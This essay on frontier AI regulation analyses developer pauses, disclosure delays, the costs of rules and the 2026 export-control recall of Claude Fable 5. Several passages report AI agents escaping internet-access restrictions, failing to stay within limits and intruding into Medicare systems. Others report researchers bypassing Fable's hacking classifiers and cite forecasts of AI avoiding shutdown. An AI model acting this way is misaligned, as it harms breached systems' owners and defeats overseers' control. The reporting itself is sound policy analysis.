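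Advocates of restraint can reasonably cite the result against a licensing system justified by biological risk alone. Supporters of narrow rules can answer that the trial should be repeated with each new generation of models, which a testing law could require. A few participants finished the sequence without any AI, which supports Kapoor and Narayanan's recommendation to screen orders.

### Do the companies restrain themselves?

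If developers reliably stopped when they saw danger, governments could leave more to them. OpenAI's behaviour after the Hugging Face attack is some evidence that developers do stop. It ended all training and use of the model responsible on 25 July. In August it announced a two-week pause in training models meant for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks after its own incidents.

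The most impressive example is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company shelved the release after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given. OpenAI gave up revenue from a finished product while it was trying to raise money and before the model was known to have harmed any customer.

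The pauses are a limited substitute for law. Most came after an agent had escaped its restrictions. The companies chose how long to stop and what would count as safe enough to resume, and outsiders could not check either decision. OpenAI said it would restart training once it was confident in its additional safeguards. That condition is sensible, but only OpenAI can declare it met.

Disclosure has been less impressive. The Australian government heard about the Medicare intrusion 83 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find the incident, by searching billions of agent runs, and another 29 to send an email about it. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where the agency responsible for Medicare did not notice it until the next day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese blamed OpenAI for the delay, with good reason, but his own government also lost time. His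 office did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email arrived.

The Medicare delay was not unusual. Manifold Security found a median of 70 days between the start of an incident and its disclosure, and only 24 per cent of the disclosures fully explained the cause. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, reported that OpenAI was planning a framework for disclosing such cases. A legal duty to warn victims promptly would burden developers very little and would have shortened the last 29 days of the Medicare delay. It would not have shortened the first 54 days unless developers also had to monitor their agents.

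A voluntary system also favors developers that don't look for problems. OpenAI and Anthropic searched their records and suffered weeks of bad publicity for what they found, while a developer that never searches has nothing to disclose. Requiring all developers to monitor and report would remove that advantage.

Anthropic's record on promises is another reason for doubt. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment, and, as Semafor reported, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Competition between developers explains the change, but it also means that Anthropic abandoned the promise when keeping it looked likely to put the company at a disadvantage. Six months later Anthropic did pause some training, and in November it adopted its 14-day wait. It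 has therefore done more than its revised policy required, but a government cannot rely on voluntary restraint that a company can end at any time.

### How far the forecasts diverge

People who know this record still disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. In a 2022 tournament organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record of predicting shorter-term events, put it at 0.38 per cent. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy.

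Forecasts of the technology differ almost as widely. In spring 2026 the institute asked its panel when AI would outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer among experts who expected this to happen this century was 2050. Amodei thinks something similar could arrive within a year or two. The institute says the median expert seems to be underestimating progress, so AI may reach this level before 2050, though not necessarily as soon as Amodei suggests.

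Discussion does little to close the gap. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg and colleagues had people who were worried about AI debate sceptics for weeks. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent, both close to where they had started. One of the most useful near-term questions they considered was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, but even an answer to that would have moved the groups only slightly closer.

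Other findings could affect policy more than they affect these estimates. Advocates of restraint would have to reconsider if a released model caused serious damage that defenders could not contain, even with its normal safeguards working. A larger biology trial would also weaken their case if it showed that current models clearly helped novices, but another null result would strengthen it.

A break-in at a company that had just passed its audit would most weaken the case for narrow rules, because it would suggest that inspectors could not judge the precautions they were approving. If outsiders confirmed that incidents had become rare after companies made their own repairs, new duties would add less protection.

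Supporters of a halt are harder to persuade, since clean test results would not be enough. They would need a method of checking a model's goals without relying on its behaviour, and evidence that the method still works on models more capable than the ones researchers developed it on.

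## What regulation costs

Rules that might have stopped the Hugging Face attack would also have had costs. Judging whether a rule is the least burdensome one that would work requires some estimate of those costs. Companies and their critics mostly quote compliance costs because those appear in budgets. The larger losses may come from products that are delayed or never released, which budgets don't record.

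| Cost | Example | Loss to society? |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | An engineer spends a month documenting tests | Yes, because the engineer could have done other work |
| Delay | Hospitals get a better model a month later | Yes, but the size depends on whether the work can wait |
| Products never built | A founder drops an idea because approval would cost too much | Yes, unless the product would have done more harm than good |
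| Transfer | A developer pays a $1 million fine | No, because the state gains what the developer loses |

Companies often present transfers as losses to society. If a review holds up OpenAI's next model and customers spend $300 million on Anthropic's instead, OpenAI loses $300 million in revenue, but society loses only the difference in how useful the two models would have been to those customers. An auditor's fee is a cost to society, even though it is the auditor's income, because the auditor could have done other work instead. A recall also disrupts customers who already depend on the model, as happened with Claude Fable 5.

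### A month's delay and a year's audits

Suppose a law makes five developers pay $10 million each for a yearly audit, a total of $50 million, and requires a 30-day review before release. The review delays a model worth $20 billion a year to its users, beyond what they pay for it and what they could get from existing models. The delay costs $20 billion × 30/365, or about $1.6 billion, which is about 33 times as much as the audits. These figures are invented, but a 30-day delay would cost more than $50 million in audits for any model worth over about $600 million a year.

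The calculation assumes that users lose everything the model would have done for them in those 30 days, but some work can wait. A publisher that wants to translate its old catalogue loses little by starting in July instead of June. If all the work could wait a month without losing value, users would lose only a month's interest on $1.6 billion, about $7 million at 5 per cent a year, which is less than the audits would cost.

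Delay destroys value when the need passes or when the benefit comes day by day. A patient whom a better diagnosis would have saved in June may be dead by July. A factory waiting for a model that would cut its energy use cannot recover the energy it wastes in the meantime. A start-up that needs the model for its own product may run out of money while it waits. Most frontier models do a mixture of work, so the review in the example costs somewhere between $7 million and $1.6 billion, probably nearer the higher figure because so much of the benefit is daily.

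A review costs more if it delays the next model than if it only runs alongside tests the developer would have done anyway. By this reasoning, the FRONTIER Act is cheap, because its audits and verifiers work continuously and no release has to wait for them. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model to build its successor could cost much more. If it delayed a successor worth $20 billion a year by the full period, the longest delay it could cause, users would lose between $3.3 billion and $4.9 billion. Legislators who want to limit the economic cost of regulation should therefore be more concerned about waiting periods than about paperwork.

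### Estimates for actual laws

Most published estimates cover only paperwork. The EU's AI Act has attracted the most estimates, which differ partly because they use different assumptions about how many companies the law covers. DataGuidance reported that a 2021 study for the European Commission estimated compliance costs at 17 per cent of total AI investment costs. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank generally critical of technology regulation, used the Commission's assessment to calculate that European businesses would pay €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and €31 billion over five years. Tech Monitor reported that a Commission official called these costs "largely overstated" because the strict duties apply only to high-risk uses of AI.

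The disagreement also concerns quality management systems, a company's internal procedures for checking and documenting its products. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Ben Mueller, who wrote the Center's study, included the cost of setting one up. Commission staff left it out, reasoning that most companies making AI systems already had one. CEPS (2021), a Brussels research institute that worked on the Commission's study, estimated the cost of setting one up at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,400 a year for maintenance, but said that only a company starting from nothing would pay the full amount.

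Those sums are serious for a small firm that sells, say, software for screening job applicants. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites similar figures from the German AI Association, which represents such firms: €300,000 a year in operating costs and more than €200,000 for certification. The European Commission has since accepted that its digital rules are too burdensome. In *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), it proposed changes that it said could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, though that figure covers much more than the AI Act.

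Compliance may cost frontier developers little relative to what they invest in a model. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models, which were stricter than the alternatives then under negotiation. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the estimate was about €1.4 million, or 0.07 per cent of an investment of roughly €2 billion. For a model trained with a hundredth as many operations, it was about €800,000, or 1.34 per cent of the investment. The Future Society assumed that five extra employees on San Francisco salaries would spend three months or more evaluating each model, and that the model would fail its first outside evaluation and need a second.

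Other assumptions make the percentages look smaller. The Future Society, which favoured stricter rules, counted the full price of the chips as part of the investment in one model, although a developer will use them for later models too. It left out the cost of delay, and it allowed only €410,000 for outside evaluation of the largest model, which would not buy much of the continuous scrutiny that the FRONTIER Act requires. But even if the true compliance cost were ten times the estimate, it would still be less than 1 per cent of the investment in the largest model.

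American estimates show even more clearly that the cost of a rule depends mainly on how many businesses it covers. California commissioned an official assessment of draft privacy rules, including rules for companies that use software to make important decisions about people. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, reports that the assessment assumed a business would need 120 hours to assess the risks of its data processing, at $56.40 an hour, and 240 to 360 hours of programmers' time to let customers opt out of automated decisions. The economists did not know whether a quarter, half or all of the 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law would have to do this, so they averaged the three possibilities and estimated that the two duties would cost about $1 billion in the first year.

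Rinehart, who works at the free-market American Enterprise Institute, thinks this estimate is too low. He says small businesses would have to hire consultants, and at $148 an hour the risk assessment alone would cost each business $17,760 instead of $6,768. He also asked three chatbots to estimate the hours, and most of their estimates were higher than the official ones, but a chatbot's guess about an untried rule is weak evidence.

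By contrast, a federal rule proposed under Biden would have required quarterly reports from no more than about 15 developers and owners of very large computing clusters. The Commerce Department expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours per company. Industry groups called this estimate far too low, and one technology executive put the cost at up to $815,500 per company. Even at that figure, 15 companies would pay about $12 million a year, or about 1.2% of the first-year cost of the two California duties.

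California's legislature had an estimate of what SB 53 would cost the state, but not of what it would cost developers. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) estimated that the Justice Department would spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year afterwards, mainly on eight staff. The committee analyzed a July 2025 draft that would have required yearly outside audits from 2030. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the final law does not require these audits.

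Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first American law to require audits of frontier developers. The requirement is annual and applies to those with more than $500 million in revenue. No official estimate of the cost appears to have been published. If an audit cost $10 million, it would take 2 per cent of revenue from a company just above the threshold and 0.02 per cent from one with revenue of $50 billion, so the burden would be heaviest for the smallest companies covered.

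### When rules stop products from appearing

None of these estimates includes products that companies decide not to build. Researchers have tried to count such products in other industries, including mobile apps after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law, took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2 per cent.

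Few people would miss most abandoned apps, but developers cannot tell in advance which ones will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps, so the law seems to have prevented successful apps as well as unsuccessful ones. Using a model of how people choose apps, Janßen and colleagues estimated that users would eventually lose 32 per cent of the benefit they got from the market. The researchers did not put a value on the privacy users gained.

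Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, argued that Google had caused much of the decline. The company was removing outdated and low-quality apps at the time, and 116,654 of them disappeared on a single day in March, well before the law took effect. Apple's store, which serves many of the same Europeans, had no similar drop. This seriously weakens the claim that GDPR drove out a third of all apps, and Google's stricter reviews may also explain part of the fall in new ones. But in a survey of 650 German app developers by Janßen and colleagues, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the law's requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one.

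The study is a useful warning about regulating the thousands of small businesses that build products on AI models, because those businesses resemble app developers. It also supports the objection to banning open-weight models, since a ban would remove a cheap starting point for many experiments at once. It is much less relevant to SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act, whose main duties fall on a few very large companies.

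Exempting small companies from a regulation gives them a reason to stay small, which can reduce innovation. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen studied this effect in France in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023). A French company that reaches 50 employees must set up a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of its payroll. Many companies stay just below that size. The economists found that fewer of them innovated, as measured by patents, and that when demand for their exports rose for reasons outside their control, they responded with less innovation than other companies did.

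They then used a model of the whole economy to estimate the total effect. The rules acted like a tax of about 2.6 per cent on profits and reduced innovation by 5.7 per cent, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 per cent. But the lost patents were for incremental improvements, apparently because companies saw little point in growing just past the threshold but still thought it worth pursuing a breakthrough that would take them far beyond it.

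Frontier developers are unlikely to copy the French companies by holding down their revenue. A company whose sales are doubling every year will not stop at $499 million to avoid an audit. The threshold of 10^26 computing operations is easier to avoid, because a developer can train a slightly smaller model and lose little. Models are therefore likely to cluster just below that threshold. Some of them could be nearly as dangerous as the models above it, so the rule would lose some of its benefit while still distorting what companies build.

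### Drugs and clean air

Approval before sale, which Amodei's proposal for frontier models resembles, has a long history in medicine. Until 1962, American drug companies had to show only that a new drug was safe, and they could start selling it after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Congress then required them to prove that the drug also worked, and to wait for the FDA's approval. "An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation" (1973), by the economist Sam Peltzman, found that companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year in the rest of the 1960s. Peltzman used earlier trends in the drug market to predict how many would have appeared without the law, and attributed the shortfall to it. He estimated that consumers lost as much as they would have from a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their drug purchases, even after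 subtracting what they saved by buying fewer ineffective drugs.

Later researchers doubted that the law had caused the whole decline in new drugs, which had begun before 1962. Drug research also became less productive in Britain, which had no such law. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the two countries in 1978 and found that American regulation had considerably raised the cost of developing new drugs but accounted for only part of the decline. The law also had benefits that are hard to measure in money. When the FDA reviewed about 3,400 products approved before 1962, it found roughly three in ten ineffective.

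The drug law is a fairly good guide to how licensing might affect AI if officials had to be convinced that each model was useful. But most proposals for frontier AI would require only that a model not be dangerous in a few specified ways, which is closer to the safety rule drug companies faced before 1962. The 60-day system also suggests that a rule could limit delay by letting a developer release its model after a fixed period unless the regulator objected. That would be risky if the regulator had too few staff to finish its tests in time.

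The Clean Air Act is the best-known case of a regulation whose estimated benefits exceeded its costs. In 1997 the Environmental Protection Agency compared the United States between 1970 and 1990 with a modelled version in which pollution controls had stayed at their 1970 level. It estimated that the Act had cost about $0.5 trillion and produced benefits of about $22 trillion, mostly by preventing early deaths. The agency was judging its own work, and some states and companies would surely have reduced pollution without the federal law. But even its lowest estimate of the benefits, $5.6 trillion, was more than ten times the cost.

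Air pollution is an externality, like the harm from a misused AI model, and the study shows that regulating an externality can be an extremely good investment. It cannot show that regulating AI would be one, because nobody knows how many catastrophes a safety audit prevents. For air pollution, researchers knew roughly how many deaths a given amount of soot or lead caused, and could measure how much of it the law had removed from the air.

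Forecasts of what a rule will cost are also more often too high than too low. In "On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates" (2000), Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared forecasts with results for 28 rules, mostly on the environment and workplace safety. The forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 and too low for only three. Sometimes companies had found cheaper ways to comply. In other cases fewer companies complied than regulators had expected, so the benefits were probably smaller too.

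That is a reason to discount the more alarming forecasts of audit costs, particularly since AI companies are good at automating paperwork. But Harrington and his colleagues looked only at direct costs, and the app and drug studies suggest that the losses from delayed or abandoned products can be large. The evidence from other industries therefore favours rules like SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act over approval before release, and gives the least support to detailed rules for everyone who uses AI.

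### What a halt would do to the economy

A halt would cost far more than any of these rules, but a commonly quoted figure gives a misleading idea of how much. AI-related investment probably accounted for about half of the roughly 2 per cent growth in American gross domestic product (GDP) over the year to September 2026, according to Bloomberg Economics estimates in NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk*. Edwards (2026), in *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*, reported that analysts at Pantheon had found in February that this investment would be shrinking without AI. Both findings cover what companies spend to build AI and leave out what anyone gains from using it.

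GDP counts a data centre when builders put it up, whether or not it ever earns a profit. Growth is the change in GDP from one year to the next. Suppose that companies in a $30 trillion economy raise their AI investment from $400 billion to $700 billion. The extra $300 billion adds one percentage point to growth. If they spend $700 billion again the following year, AI investment adds nothing to growth. If half of the original $300 billion increase goes on chips from Taiwan, the increase adds only half a point, because GDP counts only what the country itself produces.

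Subtracting AI investment from GDP also assumes that nothing would replace it. Yglesias (2026) objects in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that the resources now devoted to AI would not otherwise sit idle. Electricians could wire houses instead of data centres, and if technology companies borrowed less, interest rates might fall and make it cheaper for others to invest. This argument is stronger over several years than over several months, because an electrician can change jobs quickly but a housebuilder needs time to find land and get permits.

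Capital Economics, a forecasting firm, expects a pullback in AI investment to have a fairly mild effect. Its chief economist, Neil Shearing, estimated in November that a pullback could take about 0.3 percentage points off American growth, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession*. His colleague Stephen Brown thought a recession unlikely. Data centres take so long to build that work on current projects would continue, much of the equipment comes from abroad, and technology companies have hired few people who could lose their jobs. Taiwan and Korea, which supply the equipment, would probably suffer more. The firm also expects AI investment to fall in 2028 even without a halt, so some of this loss may come anyway.

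Others fear a much worse outcome, a collapse in AI investment. Fortune (2025) reported that Oxford Economics modelled a slump in technology investment and share prices in October 2025 and found it would cut American growth to 0.8 per cent in 2026. The slump did not arrive on that schedule, but AI has since become a larger part of the economy. Open Magazine's *AI Investment Collapse Could Expose US Economy to Shock* reports a warning from the investment bank Jefferies that the damage would spread far beyond technology companies. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo wrote in August that the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, could fall by up to 50 per cent if AI spending did not pay off. An Oxford researcher argued in The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* that a crash will come eventually and could cause a recession by damaging retirement savings and consumer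 confidence.

The forecasts differ mainly over what would happen outside the data centres. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, describes two main effects: companies build less, and people whose shares have lost value spend less. Fragile financing could make both worse. The second effect may well be larger. If Americans lost $10 trillion in share wealth and cut their spending by 3 cents for each dollar lost, which is within the usual range of estimates, they would spend $300 billion less. That is 1 per cent of GDP in a $30 trillion economy, more than three times Shearing's figure. Brown also named falling share prices as a risk to his forecast.

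Neither group was forecasting the effect of a law against frontier development. Capital Economics assumed that demand for AI services would stay firm, which is plausible if a halt left existing models on sale. But investors would suddenly have to give up the profits they expected from future models, so the result would probably be worse than Capital Economics expects and might include a recession. A slowdown announced well in advance should do less damage, because companies could finish what they had started and lenders would have time to adjust. Governments could reduce the damage in either case with lower interest rates or public spending, though high inflation would make that harder.

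A recession ends, so the more lasting cost of a halt would be the loss of the work that future models would have done. Estimates of that cost vary as much as forecasts of the technology. The Korea Times article cites Amodei's prediction that AI will raise American growth from 2 per cent a year to between 10 and 15 per cent. At 10 per cent, a one-year delay would cost about 8 per cent of GDP, or $2.4 trillion in a $30 trillion economy. The article argues that this is an illusion. It estimates that even if AI doubled productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, total output would rise by only about 20 per cent, because those industries make up about a fifth of the economy.

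Some of this would remain during a halt, since businesses could keep finding uses for the models they already had. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption takes decades, most of the benefit of today's models is still to come, and a halt of a year or two would cost relatively little. If Amodei is right about the speed of progress, a halt would cost trillions, though he would also expect it to delay much greater dangers.

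## The recall of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Forecasts of the cost of frontier regulation mostly concern rules that no government has yet enforced, but the recall of Claude Fable 5 is a real case. For 18 days in June 2026, the US Commerce Department used an export control law to keep Anthropic's newest public model off the market worldwide.

### From launch to shutdown and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two use the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable was for the general public and had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations, which used it to find and repair weaknesses in software.

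Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards, and their report reached the government. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account of the letter. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

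Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, called the order a misunderstanding but said the company would obey. Its older models stayed on sale.

The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). More than 100 American institutions regained access, but Lutnick did not mention Fable. On 30 June he announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic reopened Fable to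 the public the next day.

### How an export rule cut off Americans

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which goods, software and technology need a licence to leave the country. It can send a single company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that certain transactions now require a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the bureau had earlier used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

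Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence agencies in countries such as China or Russia will obtain an item. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that he named this risk in the letter. He did not explain what had created the risk.

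The order covered foreigners inside the United States through the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as an export to that person's home country. As the department read the rule, a Canadian programmer who used Fable in San Francisco was receiving an export to Canada, unless the programmer was a permanent resident of the United States.

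The letter did not forbid Anthropic to serve Americans. But AI companies usually require little more than an email address to open an account, and users can easily disguise their location, so it is hard to tell which users are American. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that officials knew this and used an order about foreigners to take the model away from everyone. That reading fits reports that officials tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release before they sent the letter.

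The law probably does not reach that far. Someone who uses Fable sends a question over the internet and receives an answer, but never obtains the model's trained parameters or code. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the bureau advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

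The department could answer that foreign laboratories copy American models by distillation, so access gives away some of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes, however, that the deemed-export rule explicitly excludes the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The possibility of laborious copying has therefore not been enough to make something a controlled release.

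Rozenshtein considered the legal basis plausible on a narrower theory. Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers could help someone build tools for a cyberattack. That would justify controlling those answers, or the whole model if its safeguards could not block them. The legality of the order therefore depends partly on how serious the safeguard failure was.

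### Two accounts of the safeguard failure

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave the government's account the day after the shutdown. He said a partner trusted by both sides had broken through the barrier between Fable and the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. The administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and he declined. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said officials then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and would lift them once Anthropic fixed the flaw. Rozenshtein quotes him as saying the company had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

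Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, which programmers do every day to protect their own systems. Fable found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. When Anthropic later repeated the work with other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities.

Anthropic's account changed slightly between its two statements. On 12 June it said only that Fable had found vulnerabilities. On 30 June it acknowledged that Fable had also, in one case, written code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. It added that all eight other models it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. If those tests are sound, the recall did almost nothing to hinder attackers, who could have used another model. But Anthropic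 ran the tests itself while it was trying to get its product back.

Anthropic also managed to make the fix that Sacks says the government had requested. A new classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* reports that the company had dismissed the White House's concerns before the order. Anthropic probably judged the danger better than the government did, but it might have avoided the recall by offering this fix earlier.

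Comparing Fable with weaker models doesn't resolve the government's concern either. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and nearly all human experts. A small gap in Fable's safeguards may expose no unusual capabilities, but a large one would expose more than the same gap in a rival's model. Officials therefore had reason to ask how large this gap could become, even if the first demonstration was harmless.

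The administration's case is harder to assess because other explanations appeared beside the one Sacks gave.

| Reason for the recall | Who gave it | What would have met the concern |
|---|---|---|
| Someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards | Sacks | A better classifier |
| Foreign military intelligence might use the models | Lutnick, in the letter Dawn describes | Controls aimed at particular countries |
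| A group linked to China had gained access to Mythos | Washington Examiner | Tighter checks on the few organisations with Mythos |
| The government's own systems were not yet secure | An unnamed official, quoted by Transformer | Time for the government to repair them |

These reasons are compatible, but they call for different remedies. If the last reason was the real one, Anthropic would have had no right to sell Fable until federal agencies had secured their computers, even if it had repaired every flaw in the model.

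### The quarrel with the Pentagon

The recall came during another dispute between Anthropic and the government. The company's military contract barred using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. When it refused to loosen those terms in February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a label that, according to the R Street Institute, the Pentagon had never given an American company. Anthropic was still fighting the label in court when Lutnick's letter arrived.

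Hegseth added to the suspicion that the recall was connected to the earlier disagreement. Two days after the shutdown, he posted that the Pentagon had removed Anthropic from its building "forever" and that each passing day proved this right (Fortune, 2026). Sacks denied any connection. The blogger Manton Reece (2026) thought Sacks might be right, but that mistrust on all sides had surely influenced the decisions.

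Critics also pointed out that the government left comparable models alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale without new controls, although R Street said the same technique worked on it. This is the best evidence of unequal treatment, but it is weaker than it seems. DW reported that in late June, before OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, the government asked the company to limit the model to vetted partners at first. OpenAI agreed, whereas Anthropic, according to Sacks, had refused a request before it received an order.

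Other facts also count against revenge as the whole explanation. Amazon, which raised the alarm, has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little to gain from a false report. The Commerce Department, not the Pentagon, sent the letter, and it lifted the controls within three weeks. A real security concern probably set off the recall, though the feud may explain why a disagreement about one technique turned so quickly into a worldwide shutdown.

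### Counting the loss

Anthropic's sales were running at $47 billion a year in May, according to Fortune (2026). Eighteen days at that rate come to $47 billion × 18/365, or about $2.3 billion. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* puts actual revenue for the 91 days of the second quarter at $11.6 billion, and 18 days' share of that is also about $2.3 billion.

This would be the loss only if Anthropic had sold nothing for 18 days. (Sales were rising fast, so late June may have been busier than the average. At the third quarter's average rate, the figure would be $3.3 billion.) The company went on selling all its older models, and Fable had been available for only three days, so few customers could have moved much of their work to it. If Fable would have brought in a tenth of revenue, and half of that spending went to Anthropic's older models instead, the company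 would have lost about $115 million. Nobody has published the real proportions, but the lost sales were probably far below $2 billion.

Revenue continued to grow, though more slowly than in the spring, reaching $16.8 billion in the third quarter, which began on the day Fable returned. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, attributed the slowdown to several causes, including disappointing models, stronger competition and customers' dislike of Fable's rules on keeping their data. Those rules are a cost of safety, because Anthropic stores customers' data for 30 days to catch people trying to get past its safeguards.

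Investors faced a longer-lasting risk that the government might impose another ban. During the ban, FutureSearch cut its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would list its shares by 21 May 2027 from about 88 per cent to 78. Anthropic nevertheless filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the public document that precedes a share sale, on 26 October. In the prospectus, it warned that government actions could reduce revenue, disrupt the business and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

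Some of Anthropic's lost sales were only a transfer to its competitors, but customers bore costs that do not appear in Anthropic's accounts. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to find every internal tool that used the models, including any that switched to the latest model automatically, and disable or redirect it. Organisations that protect critical infrastructure lost Mythos for two weeks. The loss also weakened allied countries' cyber defences, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

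R Street expects the greatest harm to come later, as foreign governments conclude that Washington can cut them off from American AI without warning and start building or buying alternatives. That is plausible for governments that already wanted independence from American technology, but losing one model for 18 days may not persuade many others to pay for alternatives.

All this might have been justified if it had prevented a serious attack. If the bypass had given thousands of criminals the full abilities of Mythos, the damage could easily have exceeded $2.3 billion. On Anthropic's evidence, the recall prevented very little, and its main benefits were a better classifier and the company's promise to give officials earlier access to new models.

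### Amodei's three tests

The recall did worst on collateral damage. Department officials were worried about foreign intelligence agencies and hackers, but the people who lost access were overwhelmingly ordinary users, including Americans, whom the order did not mention. The recall also took a defensive tool away from the organisations most likely to face the attacks they feared.

The recall gets a mixed result on simplicity. Anthropic could easily understand what it had to do, but no one could have worked out, even from the letter, how serious a bypass must be to justify a recall. Anthropic argued that if a narrow bypass were enough, no developer could release a new model. The argument is self-interested but fair, since no company has yet made a model that nobody can trick.

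The department also had less burdensome options. It could have set a deadline for the repair and imposed a penalty for missing it. It could have ordered Anthropic to pass suspicious requests to an older model, as Fable now does whenever the new classifier blocks one. Or it could have limited the order to the countries named in the regulation it cited. According to Sacks, officials had first tried simply asking. Amodei's refusal gave officials a reason to compel a repair, but it did not require them to restrict the whole model.

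Even as a precaution, the order was poorly targeted. It did not stop an American from using Fable to attack a bank or from passing its answers to a foreign government. It kept the model from potential attackers only because Anthropic blocked access for everyone.

### Standard, notice, evidence and appeal

A government can recall a product fairly even if it turns out to have been wrong about the danger. The company should be able to find out beforehand what counts as too dangerous, get some warning, see the evidence, and appeal the decision to someone other than the official who made it. Amodei had asked for similar protections days earlier, when he proposed a power to block unsafe models.

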